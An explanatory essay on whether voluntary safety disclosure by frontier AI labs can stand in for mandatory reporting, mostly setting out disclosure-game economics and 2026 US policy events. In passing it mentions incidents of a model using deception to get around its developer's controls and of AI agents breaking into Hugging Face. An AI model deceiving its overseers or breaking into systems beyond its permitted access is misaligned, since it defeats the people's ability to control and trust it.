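# Voluntary safety disclosure by AI labs to a regulator who then sets the rules

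## Who holds the evidence and who sets the rules

Voluntary safety disclosure means that an AI company shows a government evidence about the dangers of its models when no law requires it to. The companies that matter most here, known as labs, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The regulator is an agency or legislature that reads the evidence and then decides what the lab must do, what it must pay and what happens if it breaks the rules.

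Labs know much more about their models than regulators do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) starts from this gap and argues that developers should report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Governments still have to act in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written about California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. Evidence that labs volunteer could help with this dilemma because it requires little of the regulator and can arrive before any statute does, but the labs choose what to show.

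The order of events creates the difficulty. A lab trains and tests a model, and learns things that nobody outside the lab knows. It then chooses which results to disclose and how precisely to state them. The regulator reads the disclosure, may draw conclusions from what is missing, and sets the lab's obligations. Finally, the lab decides whether to deploy the model on those terms or shelve it. Real labs and regulators repeat this process with every new model, so reputations carry over from one round to the next, but the simplest economic models cover only a single round.

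### What a lab can show

Most safety evidence begins with capability tests, which measure whether a model can, for instance, find and exploit software flaws or help someone build a biological weapon. Outsiders usually learn the results from a system card, a document that a lab publishes alongside a new model. According to a guide to the reporting laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the American state laws call for this document to include a summary of the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

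A safety framework is a more general document that describes how a lab will assess and handle catastrophic risks and how it will prevent the theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It is evidence of the lab's intentions and procedures, and a lab can write an excellent one without revealing anything about the model it is about to release. Incident reports, by contrast, describe particular failures after they happen, such as a theft of weights or a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls.

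Outside audits should carry more weight because someone other than the lab does the checking, but how much more depends on what the auditor checks. Illinois will require annual audits of large labs from 2028. METR points out that these will establish whether a lab followed its own framework and published the required reports, "but not whether the models are safe".

Economists who study disclosure usually assume that evidence is verifiable, meaning that a lab can withhold it or leave it vague but cannot fake it. A signed test log comes close to this, but even a genuine log may not answer the regulator's question. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this objection to a proposed governance framework in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It said that there were no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, or even cyber and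 biological capabilities, and that the proposal left a government centre to develop the methods later with the firms it would measure. Incident reports have a similar weakness. The United States passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022 and, according to the Institute, still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

### What a regulator can set

The regulator's powers range from requiring paperwork to prohibiting conduct. California can fine a large lab up to $1 million per violation if the lab fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. Illinois will also charge labs a share of the cost of administering its law, and can charge a lab another $1,000 for each day it operates without a current disclosure statement on file.

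Proposals before the US Congress go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Waiting periods are another option. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes a legal speed limit on using AI to build better AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law.

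The burden is the total cost to the lab of the obligations and payments that the regulator sets. The payments, which economists call transfers, are the fees, fines, taxes and subsidies that pass between the lab and the regulator. A regulator can set a transfer at almost any level, whereas a release ban is all or nothing.

### One lab, one regulator

Suppose a lab has finished a model. The model is worth deploying under a regulatory burden of up to $10 million if its safeguards extend cheaply to new uses, but only up to $6 million if they don't. The lab knows which case is true and has internal tests and cost estimates that would prove it. The regulator does not know and considers the two cases equally likely.

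In game theory terms, the lab is the sender, the regulator is the receiver, and the lab's private knowledge is its type. The two types here are a $10 million lab and a $6 million lab, though a type could instead be how dangerous the model is. Evidence works as it does in *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024), which studies disclosure to a receiver who then sets the terms. The sender may name any set of types that includes its true one. So the $10 million lab can prove "my limit is $10 million" but not "my limit is $6 million". It can also state "my limit is $6 million or $10 million", which is true but gives the regulator no new information.

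Suppose the regulator wants the heaviest burden the lab will accept, because the burden pays for testing and monitoring, and that it places no value on a shelved model. Real regulators are more complicated, but this describes one that demands as much as it can without making the lab walk away. Without evidence, the regulator can expect the lab to accept a $6 million burden every time. The lab would accept a $10 million burden only half the time, for an average of $5 million. The regulator therefore sets $6 million. The $10 million lab keeps the $4 million difference, and the $6 million lab breaks even.

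Suppose both types stay silent. If the $10 million lab proved its limit, its burden would rise to $10 million and it would lose its gain. The $6 million lab would face the same $6 million with or without proof. Because both types stay silent, the regulator learns nothing from silence and is right to keep the original odds. This is an equilibrium because neither side gains by acting differently, and the regulator's beliefs fit both the evidence and the way each type behaves. It is also pooling, because both types send the same message and the regulator cannot tell them apart.

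A pattern in which only the $10 million lab disclosed would fail this test. Silence would mark a lab as the $6 million type and bring it the lighter burden, so the $10 million lab would do better to stay silent too. A second pattern passes. The $6 million lab proves its limit, the regulator takes silence as the mark of a $10 million lab and sets $10 million, and neither type can improve on what it gets. The regulator then averages 8 instead of 6. The same setup can therefore leave the regulator knowing either nothing about the lab's type or everything.

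### Disclosure, promise and duty

In public debate, people often use "voluntary" for two different arrangements. In voluntary disclosure, the lab sees its results before deciding, item by item, what to show. In a voluntary promise, the lab commits in advance to hand over certain evidence, whatever the results, but faces no legal penalty if it does not. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires the lab to hand over specified evidence and penalizes it if it does not.

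Much of the American system in 2026 relied on voluntary commitments. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, asks labs to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with the president. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding AI safety bills that same month. The Next Web described the weakness of such arrangements in its report on the government's testing agreements with labs. A company that finds dangerous capabilities in its model could lawfully decline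 to submit it and release it anyway, and the testing centre has no subpoena power.

Some disclosure is already mandatory in California and the European Union, and will be in New York and Illinois from January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI gives the usual reason for requiring it, which is that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious incidents voluntarily. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates the market for AI models, with a regulator that can ask for public safety pledges or, as a separate action, require safety reports. In the rule-based version, the regulator must wait three months between requests for pledges and six months between reporting mandates.

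A promise to disclose differs from a disclosure in its timing, because the lab makes the promise before seeing its results. If it keeps its word, it can't hide the bad ones. In information design, the economists' benchmark for promises that are always kept, someone commits in advance to a rule for revealing information, and everyone can rely on it. A promise without penalties is weaker, because once a bad result arrives, the lab has the same motive to withhold it as a lab that never promised, apart from the damage to its reputation.

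The line between voluntary and required disclosure can also shift. A lab in California writes its own safety framework, but the state can fine the lab for departing from it, so the commitments the lab chose become binding. Requests that were voluntary in name but came to have the force of an order caused more argument in 2026.

### When the reader writes the terms

The question is whether voluntary disclosure can replace mandatory reporting when the regulator who reads the evidence also sets the lab's terms. It can only if it lets the regulator set terms about as good as those it could set with evidence the lab was required to provide.

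The question is hard because the regulator sets the rules after seeing the lab's evidence. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who can prove to a seller how much she values a good before the seller names a price. If she proves that she values it highly, she pays more. A lab is in much the same position. Evidence that it could tolerate a 90-day wait before release gives the regulator a reason to require one, and evidence that a model is dangerous gives it a reason to require approval before release. Even reassuring evidence can work against the lab if it shows that stricter safeguards would be only a small burden.

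Events in 2026 gave labs reason to consider how a regulator might use what they disclose. In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces the June executive order to that announcement. Ten days after the order, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, and the company disabled them for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of one of these models, Fable 5, without finding a general way round them. It also says that the directive appeared to rest on a report of one narrow weakness. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again,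 according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Center, a critic of the administration, calls the resulting system "voluntary" in name only. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, in a CNBC story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The episode is mixed evidence about disclosure. Anthropic chose to make the April announcement, but the report behind the June directive seems to have come from someone else, so it would be hasty to conclude that the government punished a lab for candour. Other labs could still see how quickly a single piece of evidence can lead to a recall.

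One possible remedy is for a technical body to read the evidence and a separate body to write the rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing could be the technical body. But PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, which brings the two roles closer together.

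Another remedy would be for the regulator to publish in advance how it will respond to each kind of result. The administration, however, finalised its testing framework in August and had still not released the text in September, CBS News found in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A lab that had not seen the framework could not look up the consequences of a bad result. In the model of Ali and colleagues, too, the receiver does not commit to a response in advance, but decides after seeing the evidence.

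### What can answer the question

Economic theory can show what shrewd labs and regulators would do, and which assumption a conclusion depends on. It cannot predict which equilibrium they will reach, and under the assumptions of Ali and colleagues the possibilities range from full disclosure to none. Experiments in which volunteers play sender and receiver for money test whether people draw the inferences the theory assumes, although a volunteer with a few dollars at stake is a poor proxy for a company advised by lawyers.

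Other regulated industries provide examples of real firms facing real penalties, but any evidence those firms managed to hide is missing from the record. Audits of what AI labs publish have a similar problem. A reader can tell that a system card omits a test, but can seldom tell whether the lab never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result.

The reporting laws specify what labs must report, but they are too new to have much of an enforcement history. Their scope is also uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI found it far from clear that they covered the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only the incidents and negotiations of 2026 show the whole sequence, from private test result to public rule, with real labs and a real government. But there are few of them, and nobody can observe what would have happened that spring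 if Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos.

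## Theory: why silence should be read as bad news

The best-known result in the economics of disclosure implies that, under certain conditions, a regulator needs no reporting law because it can infer bad news from a lab's silence. Economists call this reasoning unravelling, and it goes back to two papers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could mislead buyers by leaving things out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a game of persuasion that could involve a salesman and a customer, or a regulated firm and its regulator.

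In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that holds up to 100 apples. The law forbids the seller to lie about the number of apples inside but allows silence. A label that reads "at least six apples" must then mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty.

### From one half to nothing

Here a lab takes the seller's place. The safety of its model, *s*, is equally likely to be any value from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest). The lab knows *s* and can prove it. The regulator sets its leniency toward the lab equal to the safety it expects of the model. A lab that proves a safety of 0.8 gets 0.8, and a lab about which the regulator has learned nothing gets 0.5. Every lab wants as much leniency as it can get.

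Suppose that all labs start out silent. Silence then carries no information, so the regulator rates a silent lab at the average safety, 1/2. Every lab above 1/2 would do better by proving its safety, so these labs disclose. The labs that remain silent lie between 0 and 1/2, so the regulator now rates them at 1/4. Labs between 1/4 and 1/2 would then gain by disclosing, and when they do, the rating for silence falls to 1/8. Each round halves the rating, and after nine rounds it is below a thousandth. Disclosure doesn't stop at any level *T* above 0, because silent labs between 0 and *T* would average *T*/2, and the lab at the top would rather prove *T*. Only a lab with a safety of exactly 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

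A shrewd lab can reason through these rounds in advance, predict the outcome, and disclose at once, so the rounds don't have to take place.

Milgrom's proof of the same result is shorter and does not depend on safety being evenly spread. Any lab can prove its true safety, so in equilibrium no lab gets less leniency than its safety deserves. The regulator's beliefs must also be right on average, so average leniency equals average safety. One lab could get more than it deserves only if another got less, so the regulator treats every lab as it would if it could see the lab's test results.

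If the regulator resolved to grant 1/2 whatever it saw, labs would have no reason to show anything, and the regulator would lose nothing by ignoring the empty statements it received. Milgrom ruled this out by requiring the regulator to act in its own interest after any report, even an unexpected one, and a regulator with proof that a model's safety is 0.1 would not want to treat it as 0.5.

Grossman concluded that a law against lying is necessary, but that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing if disclosure costs nothing. Such a requirement could even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits may bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. Grossman advised treating this conclusion with "extreme caution", since the result fails once disclosure is costly.

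### What the argument needs

This argument holds only if every lab wants the regulator to think its model is safer. In the example, every lab does, because the regulator is more lenient when it expects a model to be safer. The $10 million lab in the previous section did not, because proving its limit would have increased its burden. Ali and colleagues study this kind of case.

The evidence must also be verifiable. In Grossman's example, no third party could check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Grossman's answer for such cases was the warranty. Buyers may not be able to verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, and they should suspect a seller who will not cover the repair. A lab that accepted full liability for the harm its model caused would offer similar reassurance, if it could afford to pay.

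The theory requires the regulator to adopt what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", taking every vague statement to mean the worst thing it could truthfully mean. People in experiments are often less sceptical than this, and Benndorf, Kübler and Normann report that unravelling in the laboratory is generally incomplete.

The regulator must also be able to respond in small steps. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study what happens when it has only a few options. One of their examples, about a seller and a buyer, also fits a regulator that can only approve or block a release. Suppose the regulator approves when expected safety is at least 3/4, and all labs above 1/2 prove only that they are above 1/2. Their average is 3/4, so the regulator approves them all, including those between 1/2 and 3/4 that it would have blocked if it had known the truth. A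 lab at 0.9 could prove more but would gain nothing, because it is already approved. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, and the best one for the regulator, but the labs' incentives don't guarantee it. Fees or waiting periods that vary with the evidence would restore the pressure to disclose.

The other two conditions are that showing the evidence costs the lab nothing and that the regulator knows the lab has it. Both are doubtful for AI labs, and economists have worked out in some detail what happens when they fail.

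### When evidence is costly to show

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version in which the cost is the same for everyone. Let it be 0.1, in the same units as leniency. A lab that proves its safety now ends up with *s* − 0.1. If all labs below some threshold *T* stay silent, silence earns their average, *T*/2. The lab exactly at the threshold must find the two options equally good:

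*T* − 0.1 = *T*/2, so *T* = 0.2.

Labs below 0.2 therefore stay silent and receive 0.1. A lab at 0.15 would net only 0.05 by disclosing, so it prefers to be grouped with worse labs. A lab at 0.3 nets 0.2 by disclosing, so it discloses.

In this example, the threshold is twice the cost. At a cost of 0.3, labs below 0.6 stay silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more, no lab discloses. Small costs do only limited damage, since the regulator can still infer from silence that a lab is in the bottom fifth. But the bottom fifth contains the most dangerous models, which the regulator most needs to tell apart.

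Labs may dislike the arrangement too. Because the regulator's beliefs are right on average, average leniency is 1/2 whether or not labs disclose, so labs as a group gain nothing from the money they spend on disclosure. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose.

Disclosure could be costly for an AI lab for several reasons. The record of a test in which a model helped plan a biological attack may contain instructions that nobody should circulate, so an expert has to review it line by line. If the test drew on classified material, officials may have to declassify the results before the people who draft the rules can read them. Competitors might also learn something about how the lab trains its models from a detailed log. Ordinary companies respond to such costs much as the theory predicts. Smith cites research finding that American firms frequently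 redact the contracts they have to include in their securities filings.

A secure way to share evidence would therefore save labs trouble and lead to more disclosure. If it cut the cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.02, the silent group would shrink from everything below 0.2 to everything below 0.04.

Smith mentions that these models are commonly criticized for assuming a uniform cost. If evidence about the most dangerous AI models is the most expensive to redact, little changes, because the labs that built them were going to stay silent anyway. But if some safe labs face high costs, perhaps because their best evidence comes from a classified test, they will stay silent alongside the dangerous ones, and the regulator can be less sure what silence means.

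### When the lab may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers seemed reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. Costs could not explain this reluctance. Dye's explanation is that investors do not know whether a manager has the information. A manager with bad news can pretend to have no news, because managers who really have none cannot prove it.

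Suppose that only half of all labs have evidence about their model's safety, and that having it is unrelated to how safe the model is. Disclosure is free again. Take 100 labs. Fifty have no evidence, must stay silent, and have an average safety of 1/2. Of the 50 with evidence, those below some threshold *T* hide it. There are 50*T* of these, with an average safety of *T*/2. The average safety of all silent labs is then

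(50 × 1/2 + 50*T* × *T*/2) / (50 + 50*T*) = (1 + *T*²) / (2 + 2*T*).

This is what a lab gets if it stays silent. A lab at the threshold gets *T* if it discloses, and it must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the two amounts are equal. Multiplying out gives *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

About 71 of the 100 labs stay silent, and 21 of those are hiding evidence. The hiders have an average safety of about 0.21 but receive a rating of 0.414, about twice what they deserve. The labs that have no evidence are worse off, since their average safety is 0.5 and they also receive 0.414. The regulator is not naive. According to Smith, the hiders benefit even though the equilibrium threshold is the one that makes silence look as bad as possible.

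A small doubt about whether a lab has evidence reduces disclosure much more than a small cost does. If *p* is the share of labs without evidence, Smith's general equation gives a threshold of √*p* / (1 + √*p*) for this example, and labs with evidence hide it if they fall below that threshold. The threshold is 0.24 when nine labs in ten have evidence, and still 0.09 when 99 in 100 do.

When an AI lab's system card omits a test, the regulator cannot know whether the lab ran it. Milgrom's 1981 model avoids this problem by assuming that the buyer can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom left to others the case where the buyer does not know how much evidence the seller has.

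Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors, who do not know when the trading began. However long a record the manager shows them, they cannot rule out an earlier run of bad weeks. A lab's internal testing also has no obvious starting date and no fixed length, so a regulator could have the same doubt about the results a lab discloses.

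A regulator may not know which tests to ask about. Grossman conceded in a footnote that a disclosure law seems useful when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the countless possible defects of a house. AI regulation is closer to that case than to the box of apples example, since experts have not agreed on how to test for loss of control.

The regulator can infer somewhat more from a lab's silence as time passes. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) summarises a 2003 model by Hyun Song Shin in which managers receive proof of their projects' success or failure at random dates, then publish the successes and hide the failures. The longer a project goes unmentioned, the more likely it is that the manager has learned of a failure, so the market lowers its valuation of the firm. Similarly, a lab's claim that it has not yet studied some risk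 is plausible in the week of a release but much harder to believe a year later.

Regulators could also inspect labs to find out which tests exist. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, found a drawback in a similar setting, where banks choose which risk models to show a regulator. Monitoring can uncover models a bank has held back, but it also leads the bank to produce less information.

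The chance to hide bad results can affect what a firm builds as well as what it reports. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a manager who cares only about the firm's share price before the outcome becomes public. One project is certain to be worth 4. The other is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, an average of 3. If investors expect the manager to choose the safe project, they will value a silent firm at 4. The manager can then secretly choose the risky project, disclose the result if it is 6 and there is proof, and otherwise stay silent while the firm is still valued at 4. So investors cannot reasonably expect the safe choice. In the worst cases, a firm ends up worth barely half of what it could have been. A lab that cared mostly about its standing at launch would have the same reason to prefer a risky training method over a dependable one.

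### Hearing from more than one side

So far the regulator has heard only from the lab, but in practice it also hears from rival companies, outside evaluators and campaigners. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a regulator can only sometimes rely on one party to reveal what another hides. A shrewd regulator that knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need a second source, since unravelling already brings the facts out. A regulator without this knowledge or shrewdness cannot generally count on competition between the parties to make up for it, unless their interests are sufficiently opposed or the regulator is trying to advance their welfare.

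The earlier example shows the value of opposed interests. A naive regulator that treats silence as no news, and always responds to it with 1/2, never learns of a safety level below 1/2 from the lab alone. If a campaign group that wants the regulator to be strict has the same test results, the lab reveals anything above 1/2 and the group reveals anything below it. The regulator then learns the safety level in every case without having to be sceptical. If the second party were another lab that also wanted leniency, the bad results would stay hidden.

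An opponent can help a judge learn the truth even with very little evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a court case, adapted from work by Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi, in which two lawyers know the true level of damages. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure, and the defendant's lawyer responds with another. The defendant's lawyer can prove any one false figure wrong, but only one. The judge accepts the plaintiff's figure unless the defence disproves it, in which case the judge accepts the defence's figure. The plaintiff's lawyer does best by telling the truth, because the defence would disprove any exaggeration but cannot disprove the true figure. The judge therefore learns the true damages without needing to know what either lawyer wants.

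Opponents who have a lab's evidence are harder to find in AI. A rival would want a competitor held back, but it seldom has the competitor's test logs, and it is likely to join the competitor in resisting rules that would bind them both. Outsiders can sometimes produce their own evidence, as they seem to have done in the report behind the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. But they can test only the models they have access to, which usually excludes unreleased ones.

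Adding a second party can even make matters worse if each can veto disclosure. Suppose that two labs test their AI models together and may publish the results only if both agree. Everyone knows that the results exist, and publishing them is free. Ben-Porath and colleagues discuss such a model by Paula Onuchic and João Ramos. If safety is evenly spread, as before, it has an equilibrium in which the labs publish only when both AI models score above about 0.38. They stay silent 62 per cent of the time, and a lab with a bad result benefits because its partner may have been the one who refused.

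## Theory: what changes when the reader of the evidence sets the terms

Unravelling depends on labs gaining when they prove how safe they are. Ali and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the regulator uses the evidence to set the lab's burden. If a lab proves exactly how much it can bear, the regulator demands that much and leaves the lab no surplus. They find that for every outcome information design could produce, the game has an equilibrium that comes close to it.

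### A limit between 0 and 1

Let *t* be the heaviest burden under which a lab would still deploy its model, and suppose *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The lab knows *t* and can prove it. The regulator sees the lab's evidence and sets a burden *a*. If *a* is at most *t*, the lab deploys, the regulator gains *a* and the lab keeps *t* − *a*. If *a* is higher, the lab does not deploy and both get nothing.

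Without evidence, a share 1 − *a* of labs will accept a burden of *a*, so the regulator earns *a*(1 − *a*) on average. This reaches its maximum of 1/4 at *a* = 1/2. At that burden, half of labs deploy and keep 1/4 each on average, or 1/8 averaged over all labs. The other half shelve models they would have deployed under a lighter burden, and the value of those models, also 1/8 averaged over all labs, is lost.

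With full disclosure, the regulator sets each lab's burden at its limit. Every lab deploys, the regulator earns 1/2, and the labs keep nothing. This is an equilibrium if the regulator assumes that a silent lab has a limit of 1 and sets its burden at 1, because a lab then can't gain by keeping quiet. Being able to prove their limits leaves the labs worse off, since they kept 1/8 when there was no evidence.

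### Proving a range

Labs can do better than either extreme by proving only that their limit lies within a range. Suppose every lab with a limit between 1/2 and 1 proves only that. The regulator sets a burden of 1/2 for this group, because a higher burden would lose it more from labs that walked away than it gained from the rest. Labs with limits between 1/4 and 1/2 prove that range and get a burden of 1/4, labs between 1/8 and 1/4 get 1/8, and so on.

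The bands halve because that is as wide as each band can be while every lab in it still deploys. In a band from *b* to *c*, a burden of *a* gives the regulator a payoff of *a*(*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *b*), which peaks at *a* = *c*/2. If *b* is at or above *c*/2, the regulator does best to set the burden at *b*, and every lab in the band deploys. If *b* were below *c*/2, the regulator would do better to set the burden at *c*/2, and the labs below that level would not deploy.

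The top band holds half of all labs and yields 1/2 from each, which adds 1/4 to the regulator's average. The next band holds a quarter of labs, yields 1/4 from each and adds 1/16. The whole series is

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

Since every lab deploys, the two sides share the full 1/2, with 1/3 going to the regulator and 1/6 to the labs. Both do better than with no disclosure, when the regulator got 1/4 and the labs got 1/8. The labs' gain goes entirely to those below 1/2. A lab at 0.6 faces a burden of 0.5 with or without disclosure, but a lab at 0.3 can now deploy under a burden of 0.25.

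The lab at 0.6 would like the lighter burden too, but it cannot prove that its limit is below 1/2, because that is false. It could make a statement that no other lab makes, such as "my limit is between 0.3 and 0.7". The regulator would then assume that the limit is 0.7, and the lab would have to shelve its model.

All this depends on labs being able to prove ranges. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2023), an earlier paper by Ali, Greg Lewis and Shoshana Vasserman, studies the same kind of game with fewer messages. In one version, a consumer can prove her exact type or say nothing, and in another, she can prove any interval that contains it. The first version does not help labs in the burden example. A lab that proves its exact limit keeps nothing, so every lab whose limit is above the burden for silence stays silent. If that burden were below 1/2, the regulator could earn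 more from the silent labs by raising it to 1/2. The burden for silence is therefore at least 1/2, and the labs keep at most the 1/8 they would have had anyway. The second version makes the halving bands possible.

*Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) had already shown that partial disclosure can help both sides of a sale. It studied a buyer facing a seller who names the price. In the simplest case, the buyer values the item at anything from 1 to 2 and the seller values it at *c*, which is at most 1. When *c* is above 0, the seller asks 1 + *c*/2, and some sales that would have benefited both sides fail. If *c* is 1, the price is 1.5 and half of the sales fail. (Subtracting 1 from the valuations and the price gives the burden example.) A buyer who can choose what to disclose reveals just enough to make the seller lower the price, so every worthwhile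 sale goes through and both sides gain.

Glode and colleagues attribute the difference from unravelling to what the sender worries about. In the models of Grossman and Milgrom, the sender worries only about the average of the other side's beliefs. But a party that sets a price also cares how many people would refuse each price, which depends on the whole spread of types. They suggest this could help explain why agencies such as Moody's publish coarse grades when the companies they rate pay them, but continuous scores when investors pay.

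Its policy advice is that regulators need only punish false disclosures, not require particular ones. That advice is for a regulator who is not a party to the sale and wants it to go through. An AI regulator that sets a lab's burden is in the seller's position and has its own reasons to want more evidence than the lab would choose to give.

### The triangle

Under information design, a rule can sort labs into pools, at random if necessary, and the regulator learns only which pool each lab is in. A pair of payoffs is achievable if some such rule produces it.

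In *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015), Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris worked out which payoffs a seller and a buyer can achieve. Their result carries over to the burden example. The lab's average payoff can't be less than 0, because it can always shelve the model. The regulator's can't be less than 1/4, because it could ignore the pools and set a burden of 1/2 for everyone. The two payoffs can't add up to more than 1/2, which is what all the models are worth together.

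On a graph with the regulator's payoff along the bottom and the lab's up the side, these limits enclose a triangle.

| Outcome | Regulator | Lab | Place in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for both | 1/4 | 0 | Bottom left corner |
| Full disclosure | 1/2 | 0 | Bottom right corner |
| Best for the lab | 1/4 | 1/4 | Top corner |
| No disclosure | 1/4 | 1/8 | Halfway up the left side |
| Halving bands | 1/3 | 1/6 | On the sloping side, a third of the way down |

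The sloping side, which joins the lab's best outcome to full disclosure, holds all the efficient outcomes, those in which every lab deploys.

To reach the top corner, a rule has to form pools in which the regulator is only just willing to set a light burden. If half the labs in a pool have a limit of 1/4 and half have a limit of 1/2, a burden of 1/4 gives the regulator 1/4 from every lab, and a burden of 1/2 gives it the same total by taking 1/2 from half of them. If the regulator breaks the tie in favour of the lighter burden, all the labs deploy and those with the higher limit keep 1/4 each.

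In the rule of Bergemann and colleagues, every pool balances in this way. The regulator would earn the same amount by setting the burden at any limit found in the pool, and 1/2 is always one of those limits. The regulator therefore earns 1/4 on average, the same as if it had set 1/2 everywhere, and the labs keep the other 1/4. If the regulator instead broke these ties by choosing the heaviest burden, it would still earn 1/4 but the labs would get nothing, which is the outcome at the bottom left corner.

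Theorem 1 of Ali and colleagues connects this benchmark to voluntary disclosure. Under three assumptions, for every achievable pair of payoffs and every margin *ε* above 0, the disclosure game has an equilibrium whose payoffs lie within *ε* of that pair. Conversely, the payoffs of every equilibrium are achievable, because any pattern of disclosure sorts labs into pools. So almost every point in the triangle is the outcome of some equilibrium. Kleiner, one of the three economists, lists the July 2026 version of the paper as accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

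The result surprised people partly because the lab's best outcome had seemed to need a trusted go-between. Bergemann and Morris had warned in 2019 against taking the go-between literally. It would have to know every consumer's valuation and commit to passing on only part of that information, and individual consumers would have no incentive to report their valuations truthfully. In the disclosure game, the sender gives the evidence directly to the receiver, and neither has to commit to anything beforehand. The evidence does have to be verifiable. If labs could merely assert their limits, they would all claim to belong to the lowest band, and the regulator would ignore them and set 1/2.

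### The three assumptions

A lab of type *t* gets payoff *u*(*a*, *t*) when the regulator takes action *a*. A belief *G* is a probability distribution over types, and *a*\*(*G*) is the set of the regulator's best actions under that belief. If the regulator knows the type is *t*, it takes action *a*\*(*t*). A message *m* can be any closed set of types (one that includes its end points) that contains the true type.

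Under the first assumption, full revelation never helps the sender. For every type *t*, every belief *G* that does not rule *t* out, and every action *a* in *a*\*(*G*),

*u*(*a*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*a*\*(*t*), *t*).

In the burden example, a lab that reveals everything gets 0, and no belief the regulator could hold would leave it with less. This can be true even if the regulator doesn't have all the bargaining power. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the regulator or the lab proposes the terms. Evidence then matters only when the regulator proposes, and in that case the lab still gains nothing by revealing everything.

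The second assumption supplies a suspicion that will deter any stray message. Every message *m* contains a worst-case type *w* such that, for every type *t* in *m*,

*u*(*a*\*(*t*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*a*\*(*w*), *t*).

No lab that could have sent the message would be better off if the regulator mistook that lab for *w* than if the regulator knew the truth. In the burden example, *w* is the highest limit the message allows. In Grossman's apple example, the buyer instead assumes the lowest number that fits the label.

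The third assumption is continuity. First, a small change in the regulator's belief changes its best attainable payoff only slightly, and makes a distant action best only if that action was already tied for best. Second, a small change to a pool is enough to break a tie in either direction. Formally, for any belief *G* and any small *ε* and *δ*, there is another belief that raises no type's probability by more than a factor of 1 + *ε*, and under which every best action lies within *δ* of the one in *a*\*(*G*) that the sender likes most. The same is true for the action the sender likes least. For example, in a 50:50 pool of labs with limits of 1/4 and 1/2, burdens of 1/4 and 1/2 both earn 0.25. If the mix changes to 51:49, a burden of 1/4 still earns 0.25, but a burden of 1/2 earns only 0.245.

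### Why the theorem holds

The proof has two steps. In the first, Ali and colleagues consider partitional rules, which put each type in only one pool, as the halving bands do. They turn such a rule into an equilibrium by having each lab name its pool and the regulator choose the response to that pool that is best for the regulator. If the regulator hears anything else, it concludes that the lab is the worst-case type for that message.

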